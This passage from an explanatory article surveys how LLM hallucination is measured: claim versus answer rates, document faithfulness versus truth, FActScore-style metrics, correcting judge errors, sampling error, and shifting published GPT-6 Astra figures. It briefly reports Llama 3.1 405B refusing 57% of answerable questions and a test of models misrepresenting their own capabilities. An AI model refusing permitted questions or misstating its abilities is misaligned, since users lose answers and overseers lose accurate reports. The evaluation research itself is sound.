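In *The Illusion of Progress*, the five short examples made ROUGE-L and the judge agree on the best detector for Llama's answers, but not for Mistral's. With the examples, ROUGE-L accepted 28.1% of Llama's NQ-Open answers and the judge accepted 29.2%, and perplexity was the best detector on average with either set of labels. For Mistral, ROUGE-L accepted 20.9% and the judge accepted 35.8%. Answer length still ranked first with the ROUGE-L labels, while semantic entropy still ranked first with the judge's labels.

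## What do these metrics show about hallucination across different tasks?

Hallucination rates don't carry over from one task to another. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, the same person labeled three small models' answers to two question sets and found hallucinations in 72% of the HotpotQA answers and about 30% of the TriviaQA answers. The ranking of models might still carry over, in which case scores on a trivia test could help someone choose a model to answer questions about contracts. This is hard to test because metrics for different tasks count different errors.

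| Task | What graders compare the response with | What they usually count | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling short facts | A reference answer | Whole answers | Contradicting the reference answer |
| Answering from documents | The supplied documents | Whole answers or claims | Making a claim that the documents don't support |
| Writing long answers | An encyclopedia or the web | Claims | Making a claim for which the grader finds no support |

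An abstention contains no claims to check, so a claim-level metric has to either leave it out or score it as zero. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) scores it as zero. On one set of 150 questions, 116 responses were correct denials with a hallucination score of zero, and the other 34 averaged 15.5%. The average over all 150 would be about 3.5%.

### Supported by the documents, or true?

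For answers based on documents, a common measure is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, call this the answer hallucination rate (AHR). With *N* answers, and *D* for the documents supplied with each answer *a*,

$$\text{AHR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists c\in\text{claims}(a_j): D_j\not\models c\right]$$

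This is the faithfulness criterion, but the answer is checked against documents instead of a reference answer. In Jia and colleagues' example, the question is when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the passage gives the year 1889. A model answers "1889" and adds that construction took 2 years, 2 months and 5 days, with over 18,000 iron parts and 2.5 million rivets. The passage contains none of these added details, so the answer counts as a hallucination, even though they match the figures usually given for the tower. Conversely, if the passage misprinted the year as 1898, a model that repeated it would be faithful but wrong.

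A stricter count includes only claims that are both incorrect and unsupported by the documents. The table compares the two counts on the Eiffel Tower example and two invented variations.

| Claim | Supported? | True? | Counts as unsupported? | Counts under the stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Completed in 1889", as in the passage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "It has 2.5 million rivets", not in the passage | No | Yes | Yes | No |
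| "Completed in 1898", copied from a misprint | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Completed in 1898", when the passage has 1889 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*RAG Hallucination*, a metric from the AI evaluation software vendor LatticeFlow, reports the share of claims that break the stricter rule. In LatticeFlow's example, a model gives the engineering company ABB's 2023 return on equity as 21.4%, apparently the figure for 2022. The documents give 28.6%, so the claim is both unsupported and wrong.

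But the metric measures correctness against the reference answer, which may be very short. If the reference is just "1889", the correct number of rivets would still count as a hallucination. The stricter rule therefore stops true additions from being counted as hallucinations only if the reference answer includes them.

Neither the plain count of unsupported claims nor the stricter count would catch the misprint. The plain count is still the safer choice for a contract, while the stricter count is closer to what most people mean by fabrication in a general assistant.

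A score based on word overlap is a poor measure of hallucination. Jia and colleagues trained a system built on the model Qwen3-8B to avoid internal signs of hallucination. Its AHR on one dataset was 10.7 percentage points lower than that of the strongest competing system, but its average F1 score across three datasets was only 1.3 points higher.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography can contain dozens of facts, so one label for the whole text gives little information. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the origin of most current methods for long answers. As *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) describes it, FActScore splits a text into "atomic" facts and checks each against a knowledge source. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and another about the prizes. The score is the precision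 of the claims. With *S* supported and *U* unsupported claims,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{S+U}$$

An unsupported claim can still be true. Under the grading prompt in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), which follows the FActScore method, the judge must reject any claim with information that the supplied text lacks. So an answer's score drops if it includes a true fact that is missing from the person's Wikipedia article.

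Several successors try to correct this or other weaknesses. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes four of them:

- SAFE has a language model search the web for evidence on each claim, so it isn't limited to one article.
- VeriScore extracts only claims that can be verified, which leaves out opinions and advice.
- FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips some searches when the checking model is already confident. It also looks at longer passages of evidence, because a search snippet can be too short to settle a claim.
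- DnDScore rewrites claims so that they make sense alone. "She won it again in 1911" can't be checked without knowing who "she" is and what "it" was.

Precision alone rewards saying very little, since a biography consisting of one true sentence would have a precision of 100%. Some benchmarks therefore set a desired number of supported claims, *K*, and define recall as the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. Bang and colleagues set *K* at 32 for the long-answer task in HalluLens and combine precision and recall in an F1 score. An answer with one supported claim and no others would have a recall of 1/32 and an F1 of about 6%.

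The choice between precision and F1 can change a ranking. Among the 2024 models in HalluLens, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.1 405B (65.2% compared with 56.9%), but Llama had the higher F1 (62.0% compared with 58.5%) because it supplied more of the expected facts. Precision is the more relevant measure of fabrication, but a reader also needs to know how much the model wrote.

### How one claim can condemn an answer

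A model can have excellent claim precision and still produce many answers with an error. If each of *n* claims independently has a probability *e* of being false, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With a 2% chance per claim, 33% of 20-claim answers contain an error. The table gives the result for other lengths and error rates.

| Chance that a claim is false | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
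|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

To keep errors out of 95% of its 20-claim answers, a model would have to get about 399 of every 400 claims right.

Real errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get every claim in a biography wrong. Suppose 100 answers have 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false, so claim precision is 98%. If each false claim is in a different answer, 40% of the answers contain an error, but if all 40 are in two answers, only 2% do.

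The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows both kinds of rate for models that are no longer current.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
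| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The figures imply about 7.5 claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 8.8 for o3. If errors were independent, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and about 70% of o3's would contain at least one incorrect claim. The published shares are much lower, partly because they count only major errors. Errors may also cluster in the same responses, but the chart doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

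The choice of rate also changes the size of the apparent improvement. o3's rate is 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking when measured by claims and 4.6 times when measured by responses. The ranking of o3 and GPT-4o also reverses between the two measures, though the gaps between the models are small.

In the evaluation with the 116 denials, the system had a claim-level hallucination rate of 33.1% on questions about global statistics, compared with 14% to 21% on four other sets of questions. The researchers attribute the higher rate to short answers, which have only two or three claims each, so that a small difference in units or in the year of the data has a large effect on the score. This explains why individual scores vary so much but not why the average is high, since the expected share of rejected claims is the same for short and long answers if each claim has the same chance of rejection.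 The mismatches in units and years must therefore have been common.

### What the newer metrics have found

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact to score summaries written by people and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries had higher average scores on all four metrics, by 0.04 to 0.13, but which model scored best varied by metric.

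The scores also depended on the evidence used for checking. On a set of science articles, where the prompt invited explanations of technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked them only against the source. Their scores rose when the researchers used outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people more often adding true background, while models more often add fabrications. A check against the source alone counts both as hallucinations.

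Claim-level results can differ widely between tasks. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested newer models on 185 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score, 41.1%, with 44.0% precision and 45.0% recall. Claude Opus 5.5 had higher recall, 48.1%, but much lower precision, 26.4%.

In OpenAI's chart, by contrast, about 95% of the claims by the older gpt-5-thinking were correct. Working out the conclusion of a medical review is much harder than answering a typical ChatGPT query, and a claim about a treatment can be true without belonging in the review's conclusion, so the difference doesn't mean that models have become less accurate.

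### Do the metrics agree with people and with one another?

Kulkarni and colleagues, whose comparison of hallucination metrics ranked GPT-4 first, also tested whether the metrics work across datasets. They used 37 models from five families, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five methods of choosing each next word. Two of their four datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with human labels. Begin contains conversations based on supplied knowledge, and HaluEval contains conversations and question answering. The other two were FaithDial, which also contains knowledge-based conversations, and TruthfulQA.

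The metrics included word overlap, similarity of meaning, trained classifiers, a method that generates questions from a response and checks the answers, and GPT-4 as a judge. Few of them matched the human labels consistently:

- Critic, a classifier trained on conversations, did very well on Begin but worse than chance on HaluEval.
- A consistency score from UniEval, a suite of trained evaluators, was at or below chance on all the labelled data.
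- A combination of several metrics came a close second to GPT-4.

The metrics also gave conflicting results. Kulkarni and colleagues found significant agreement between them on only one of Begin's three parts. UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts on Begin, so responses that scored higher on one tended to do worse on the other.

On the other two parts of Begin, the consistency score and one similarity score labelled every response a hallucination. This was often right because humans had labelled most of those responses hallucinations too, so the two scores' correct labels overlapped heavily with those of better metrics. A researcher who looked only at the overlap would conclude that a metric that can't tell responses apart was nearly as good as GPT-4.

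The measured effect of model size on hallucination differed between datasets. For four of the nine metrics in one set of tests, size had a statistically significant effect on either TruthfulQA or FaithDial, but not on both. For example, the *p*-value for the Critic metric was below 0.001 on TruthfulQA and 0.289 on FaithDial. A metric that has only been validated on conversations therefore needs to be validated again before anyone uses it on factual questions.

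These experiments used models and a GPT-4 judge that are now old, and they don't cover summaries or long answers. Newer judges are better, but a recent cardiology audit shows they can still make many mistakes on difficult material.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked by hand the work of an automatic fact-checker. They wrote 160 questions about four European guidelines for heart disease and had GPT-5.4 answer them from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into claims, compared every claim with five retrieved passages and flagged those that the guidelines seemed to contradict. They tested four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times, which produced 606 flags.

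| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 46.9% |
| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 38.8% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8.3% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Many of the 606 flags were repeats, because the checker evaluated the same claim in several runs or with several retrieval methods. The flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which more were checker errors (75) than true hallucinations (59).

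The last row of the table shows how a claim can be wrong by one standard and right by another. A model may accurately repeat an earlier guideline that it learned. A doctor who needs the current advice would call that answer wrong, but the model hasn't made anything up.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that trusting the checker would overstate the number of detected hallucinations about twofold. This is right for the claims it flagged, but the overall hallucination rate may not be twice too high, because the checker also missed errors. A doctor reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. From these, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274.

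The checker wrongly flagged 322 claims as hallucinations and missed about 452 that were wrong. These errors largely cancel out, so the flagged share, 4.1% of the claims it either accepted or flagged, is close to the estimated true rate of 4.9%. That estimate is rough because the 95% interval for missed errors runs from 95 to 963, which puts the true rate between 2.5% and 8.4%.

A stronger checker would help only partly. The researchers gave the same passages and instructions to GPT-5.4, which confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but repeated 113 of the 235 checker errors. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have been too lenient towards some of them. The human labels are limited too, because the audit protocol had the doctor confirm the true hallucinations but not the claims that the researchers had classed as checker errors.

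Most of the 59 true hallucinations were close to the correct answer. In 25, the model gave a wrong number, such as a cut-off or a dose, and in another 14 it changed the strength or direction of a recommendation. Only six cited part of the guidelines for something it doesn't say. These errors can be dangerous, but they are quite different from those RIKER's trap questions test for, such as inventing a rent for a tenant who doesn't exist. A wrong number would barely lower an overlap score.

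### Do model rankings carry over?

Researchers have rarely tested the same models on several hallucination tasks. One of the best sources is *The FACTS Leaderboard* by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) at Google, which gives scores for 15 models. Three of its four tests are relevant here: short questions answered from memory, questions that require web search, and long answers based on a document. The fourth uses images.

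Rank correlations calculated from the published scores measure how similarly the tests rank the models. A correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For the memory and search tests, the last column uses accuracy on attempted questions, which removes the effect of abstentions. The document test has only one score.

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation, by accuracy | Rank correlation, by accuracy on attempted questions |
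|---|---|---|
| Memory and documents | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Memory and search | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Documents and search | 0.04 | 0.34 |

All of these correlations are weak. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on short factual questions answered from memory, with 57.1%, but fourteenth on documents, with 36.2%. GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth on memory, with 16.0%, but seventh on documents, with 58.3%. Someone who used the memory scores to choose between these two models for document work would have picked the worse one.

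With only 15 models, the correlations are very uncertain. The correlation of 0.28 between memory and documents is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The selection of questions may also have distorted the rankings. Cheng and colleagues removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and used Gemini models to filter some of the rest. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first and second on documents but near the bottom on search. Without these two models, the correlation between accuracy on documents and accuracy on search rises from 0.04 to 0.54.

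Model rankings seem to carry over better between tasks that depend on the same ability. The three new tasks in HalluLens test what a model does without supplied documents. For its 13 models from 2024, the rank correlation between the hallucination rate on short questions and precision in long answers is 0.62. The correlation is also 0.62 between short questions and questions about invented entities, and 0.48 between long answers and questions about invented entities.

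Even where results correlate across tasks, an individual model can be an exception. GPT-4o had the highest precision in long answers and the third-lowest hallucination rate on short questions, but it came tenth on invented entities. Part of the correlation may come from a general tendency to refuse. Llama 3.1 405B, which had the lowest hallucination rate on both short questions and invented entities, refused 57% of the short questions, although all of them had answers.

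*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a similar link between writing accurately and detecting errors. Among 14 models, those with higher FActScores on Chinese descriptions of people, places and other entities were generally better at marking the false parts of a text, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The researchers suspect that both tasks depend mainly on how many facts a model has stored.

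Memory helps much less when the facts are in a document. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) summarizes a 2025 leaderboard for summaries and answers based on articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate of the selected models, 6.26%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%. Both also ranked high on the FACTS document test. Yet on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a hallucination rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. The two benchmarks use different denominators, so 6.65% can't be compared directly with the AA-Omniscience figure, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's position relative to other models changes greatly.

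Results also vary across document tasks. Roig found that models with similar scores for finding facts could have very different rates of inventing them. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, only five of the ten most faithful models were also in the top ten for question answering. Both scores came from the same question-answering tests, so the same tests can produce different rankings depending on what is scored.

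Two tests can also rank models similarly for reasons unrelated to hallucination. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of 53 models on a wide range of capability and safety benchmarks. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or a model judge, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept. None of the 11 concepts studied was hallucination, but hallucination benchmarks that all rely on model judges may likewise agree partly because the judges prefer the same kind of answer.

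The usual solution, averaging several tests, can hide important differences. In an extreme case from safety testing, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found in *SSP-Bench* that a ranking based on nine older tests had almost no relation to one based on newly generated harmful requests. Two of the nine tests measured harmful language in a model's output instead of its willingness to refuse. Without those two, the rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order).

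An average hallucination score can hide differences between tasks. On FACTS, o3 scores 52.0 overall and GPT-5 mini scores 45.9, although GPT-5 mini is far better at answering from documents. A good result on short questions is reasonable evidence about other tasks that rely on memory, but weak evidence about answers from documents. For contracts, the most useful ranking comes from a test on contracts that counts false claims and unsupported claims separately.

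## How can a measured rate be corrected and reported?

Even when a test suits its task, the measured rate is imperfect because the judge mislabels some answers and a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Researchers can correct for the judge's mistakes if people have labelled some of the answers, and they can calculate how much the result might vary with the choice of questions.

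### Correcting for the judge's errors

The usual correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts. The judge's flags are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{true rate}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true rate})$$

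Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model judges and adds a confidence interval. Researchers have since used it outside hallucination research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points from different reviewers of a paper as similar or not. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8% on 164 pairs with known labels, and the researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

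Valjakka and colleagues' counts for Mistral-7B's 300 answers make a good worked example. GPT-5-mini judged the answers using the factual-correctness prompt.

| | Judge: hallucination | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucination | 129 | 24 | 153 |
| Human: acceptable | 32 | 115 | 147 |
| Total | 161 | 139 | 300 |

The judge's rate is 161/300, or 53.7%, while the human rate is 51.0%. Sensitivity is 129/153, or 84.3%, and specificity is 115/147, or 78.2%. The correction gives

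$$\frac{0.5367+0.7823-1}{0.8431+0.7823-1}=\frac{0.3190}{0.6254}=0.510$$

This matches the human rate, as it must when the error rates come from the same 300 answers. The match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the correction is useful, since anyone with human labels for every answer doesn't need a judge. In practice, researchers have people label a sample, then apply the judge's error rates on that sample to the answers that only the judge has labelled.

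### Borrowing error rates from another model

Researchers can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model it grades only if the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates whichever model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this condition a "judge-invariance assumption."

GPT-5-mini doesn't meet that condition. On Llama-3-8B's answers to the same questions, its sensitivity was again 84.3%, but its specificity was 91.0%. Correcting Mistral's rate with these figures gives 59.3%, which is 8.3 percentage points too high. The uncorrected rate was 2.7 points too high.

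The error comes from the false alarms. At a specificity of 91.0%, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 13 of Mistral's 147 acceptable answers, but it flagged 32. The formula treats the other 19 as signs of real hallucinations. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in specificity. Mistral's answers were longer, which may have made them harder to judge.

The same thing happens with every other pair of models in the study:

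| Answers from | Human rate | Judge's rate | Corrected with Llama's error rates | Corrected with Gemma's error rates | Corrected with Mistral's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 48.6% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 53.7% | 59.3% | 63.1% | 51.0% |

All six corrections that use error rates borrowed from another model are further from the human rate than the judge's uncorrected rate is. The worst, which corrects Gemma's rate with Mistral's error rates, is off by 17 points. The human-labelled sample therefore has to come from the model being measured, and it should be a random sample of that model's answers to the same kinds of question.

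The sample also has to use the same unit as the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that monitored customer transactions, measured how many recurring failure patterns the judge caught, but used that result to correct a rate per conversational turn. Because of this mismatch, the researchers treat their correction, which raised the rate three- to sixfold, as a rough illustration. Similarly, a judge's sensitivity to false claims can't be used to correct the share of answers that contain a false claim.

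### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is zero for a judge that guesses at random, so the formula has no solution. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires the judge to do better than guessing. A judge that does only slightly better is also of little use, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

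GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt is an extreme case, because it accepted only 3 of Mistral's 300 answers. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 2.0%, so the divisor is 0.02. The correction lowers its measured rate from 99.0% to 51.0%. If the judge had accepted four of 300 new answers instead of three, the same error rates would give a corrected rate of 34.7%, about 16 points lower.

A corrected rate can also fall below zero if the judge flags fewer answers than its estimated false-alarm rate alone would produce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend products or films that aren't in a catalogue. People had found only three titles missing from the film catalogue, so one of the judge's two error rates depended on those cases. Three of the four corrected film rates were negative. For Amazon products, the corrected rates were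 between 44.4% and 65.4%.

Some researchers replace a negative corrected rate with zero, as in the study of AI reviewers, but zero can still be wrong. In one batch from *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing, although people had confirmed 23 defects. The formula gives a rate of zero or less for that batch, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

Low rates are the hardest to correct because false alarms can outnumber real hallucinations. With a specificity of 91.0%, GPT-5-mini would flag 9% of the answers from a model that never hallucinated. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate at low rates, because a random sample of 300 answers from a model with a true rate of 4% would contain only about 12 hallucinations.

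### How much depends on the questions?

Even with perfect labels, 300 questions are only a sample of those that researchers could have asked. If *p* is the rate and *n* the number of independently chosen questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Mistral's human rate of 51.0% on 300 questions, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 45% to 57%. The table gives the approximate margin on either side for other test sizes.

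| Number of questions | 95% margin at a rate of 50% | 95% margin at a rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.2 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. At a rate of 4%, the margin is smaller in points but larger relative to the rate. With 300 questions, a measured 4% could reflect a true rate of 2% or 6%. More questions don't reduce a judge's bias. If GPT-5-mini overestimated Mistral's rate by 2.7 points on 5,000 questions too, that bias would be about twice the margin.

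Correcting the bias adds uncertainty, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Suppose people label a random 300 of Mistral's answers and GPT-5-mini labels another 5,000. If the judge's error rates are those in the worked example, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The 300 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.9 points, so the researchers would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

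A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers, makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the human rate and uses the judge only to check whether the human-labelled sample was typical:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{human rate}+\lambda\times(\text{judge's rate on the other answers}-\text{judge's rate on the human-labelled answers})$$

Researchers choose the weight λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.6 here. If the judge flagged 55.0% of the other 5,000 answers and 53.7% of the labelled ones, the estimate would be 51.0% + 0.6 × 1.3, or 51.8%, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula works better when the judge is more accurate or when the human-labelled sample deliberately includes extra hallucinations.

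### Comparing models on the same questions

Mistral's human rate is 6.3 points higher than Llama's. If the two models had answered separate random sets of 300 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.1 points, and a gap of 6.3 points could easily be due to chance.

Separate sets could also differ in difficulty. At the human rates for HotpotQA (72.3%) and TriviaQA (30.3%), a test with equal numbers of questions from both would give 51%, and a test with three TriviaQA questions for every HotpotQA question would give 41%. The ten-point gap would come entirely from the mix of questions.

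Asking both models the same questions, as Valjakka and colleagues did, can reduce the standard error of the difference, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose there are 75 of these, with Mistral wrong on 47 and Llama wrong on 28. This split is invented, but it gives the published gap of 19 answers. The standard error then falls to about 2.9 points, and McNemar's test, which checks whether a split as uneven as 47 to 28 is likely by chance, gives a *p*-value of about 0.04. The size of this reduction depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. If their failures were unrelated, they would differ on about 150 questions and the standard error would be 4.1 points again.

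The same test can compare two prompts for a judge. Valjakka and colleagues used it and found that GPT-5-mini did significantly better with the factual-correctness prompt (*p* < 0.0001 for all three generators).

Asking each model the same questions doesn't remove errors that the judge makes more often for one model. By GPT-5-mini's labels, Mistral's rate is 11.0 points higher than Llama's, not 6.3. A paired test on those labels would make the gap look more certain than it is, so each model needs its own human-labelled sample.

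### GPT-6 Astra's changing hallucination rate

A case from September 2026 shows how little a published rate can tell readers when this information is missing. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3 in a blog post with a table of test results. For *Fortune*, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post:

| Copy of the post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
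|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI had briefly withdrawn the post on the first afternoon. It would not disclose its reasons but said they were unrelated to the test results. Several other scores changed too, some in favour of Astra and some in favour of competing models.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users would get. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also thought that late changes were normal before a launch, but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise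 a score.

The explanation is plausible, but a few points of noise matter much more at 4.2% than at 50%. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned to exactly their earlier values. That looks more like a switch between two set-ups or grading methods than random variation. Astra did better than Sol in every version, but Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first version and 4.7 times in the second, so the size of the improvement depends on which version a reader saw.

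The number of test questions would help show whether chance could explain the change. If the two results came from separate random samples, a drop from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance with fewer than about 475 questions per sample, but not with several thousand. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, had "barely any details about the evaluation" and didn't give the number of test questions.

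OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. The test measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. It presents the results in a chart without giving the number of conversations. The card's change log, which runs to September 29, records a correction to the health scores after a configuration mistake, but no change to the hallucination results.

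It is unclear whether this test produced the 4.2%. OpenAI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra* lists the figure under "Alignment" as an "internal hallucination benchmark", without a footnote or the number of questions. The same post mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities. It also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities in one test, which fits the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. The benchmark may therefore measure something like false claims to have a certain tool, rather than false claims about the world, but OpenAI doesn't specify. A Dutch version of the post from September 10 still has the same two figures.

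Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on AA-Omniscience, which excludes fully correct answers from the denominator. Both sources agree that Astra hallucinates less than Sol, but a reader who saw only "4.2%" in one place and "51%" in another could not tell that the two rates measure different things.

### What a report should include

The table lists the information that readers need to interpret a rate, with Mistral's answers as an example.

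| What to report | GPT-5-mini's labels for Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Factual correctness: one false specific detail makes the whole answer a hallucination |
| Treatment of refusals | Not hallucinations, but included in the total |
| Denominator | All answers |
| Labelling method | GPT-5-mini with the published factual-correctness prompt |
| Human-checked sample | All 300 answers, labelled by the same criterion: sensitivity 84.3%, specificity 78.2% |
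| Number of questions | 300, about 100 from each of three datasets |
| Result | 53.7% by the judge's labels; 51.0% by the human labels, with a 95% interval of 45% to 57% |

If the benchmark allows refusals, the report should give the rate along with the counts of correct answers, partly correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need or apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

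If the labels come from an overlap score, the description of the labelling method has to specify the exact score, the threshold τ and whether an answer that scores exactly τ passes. Researchers should also plot the measured rate for every threshold from 0 to 1, which takes almost no extra work once they have the scores. The curve never falls as the threshold increases, because a higher threshold never turns a wrong label into a right one. If the curve is nearly flat around the chosen threshold, the choice hardly affects the rate. If it is steep, a single figure is misleading. Plotting two models on the same chart shows whether their curves cross. If they do, which model appears to fabricate less depends on the threshold.

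Publishing the answers themselves is even better, because readers who prefer another criterion can relabel them. Valjakka and colleagues released all 900 of their answers with the human labels.
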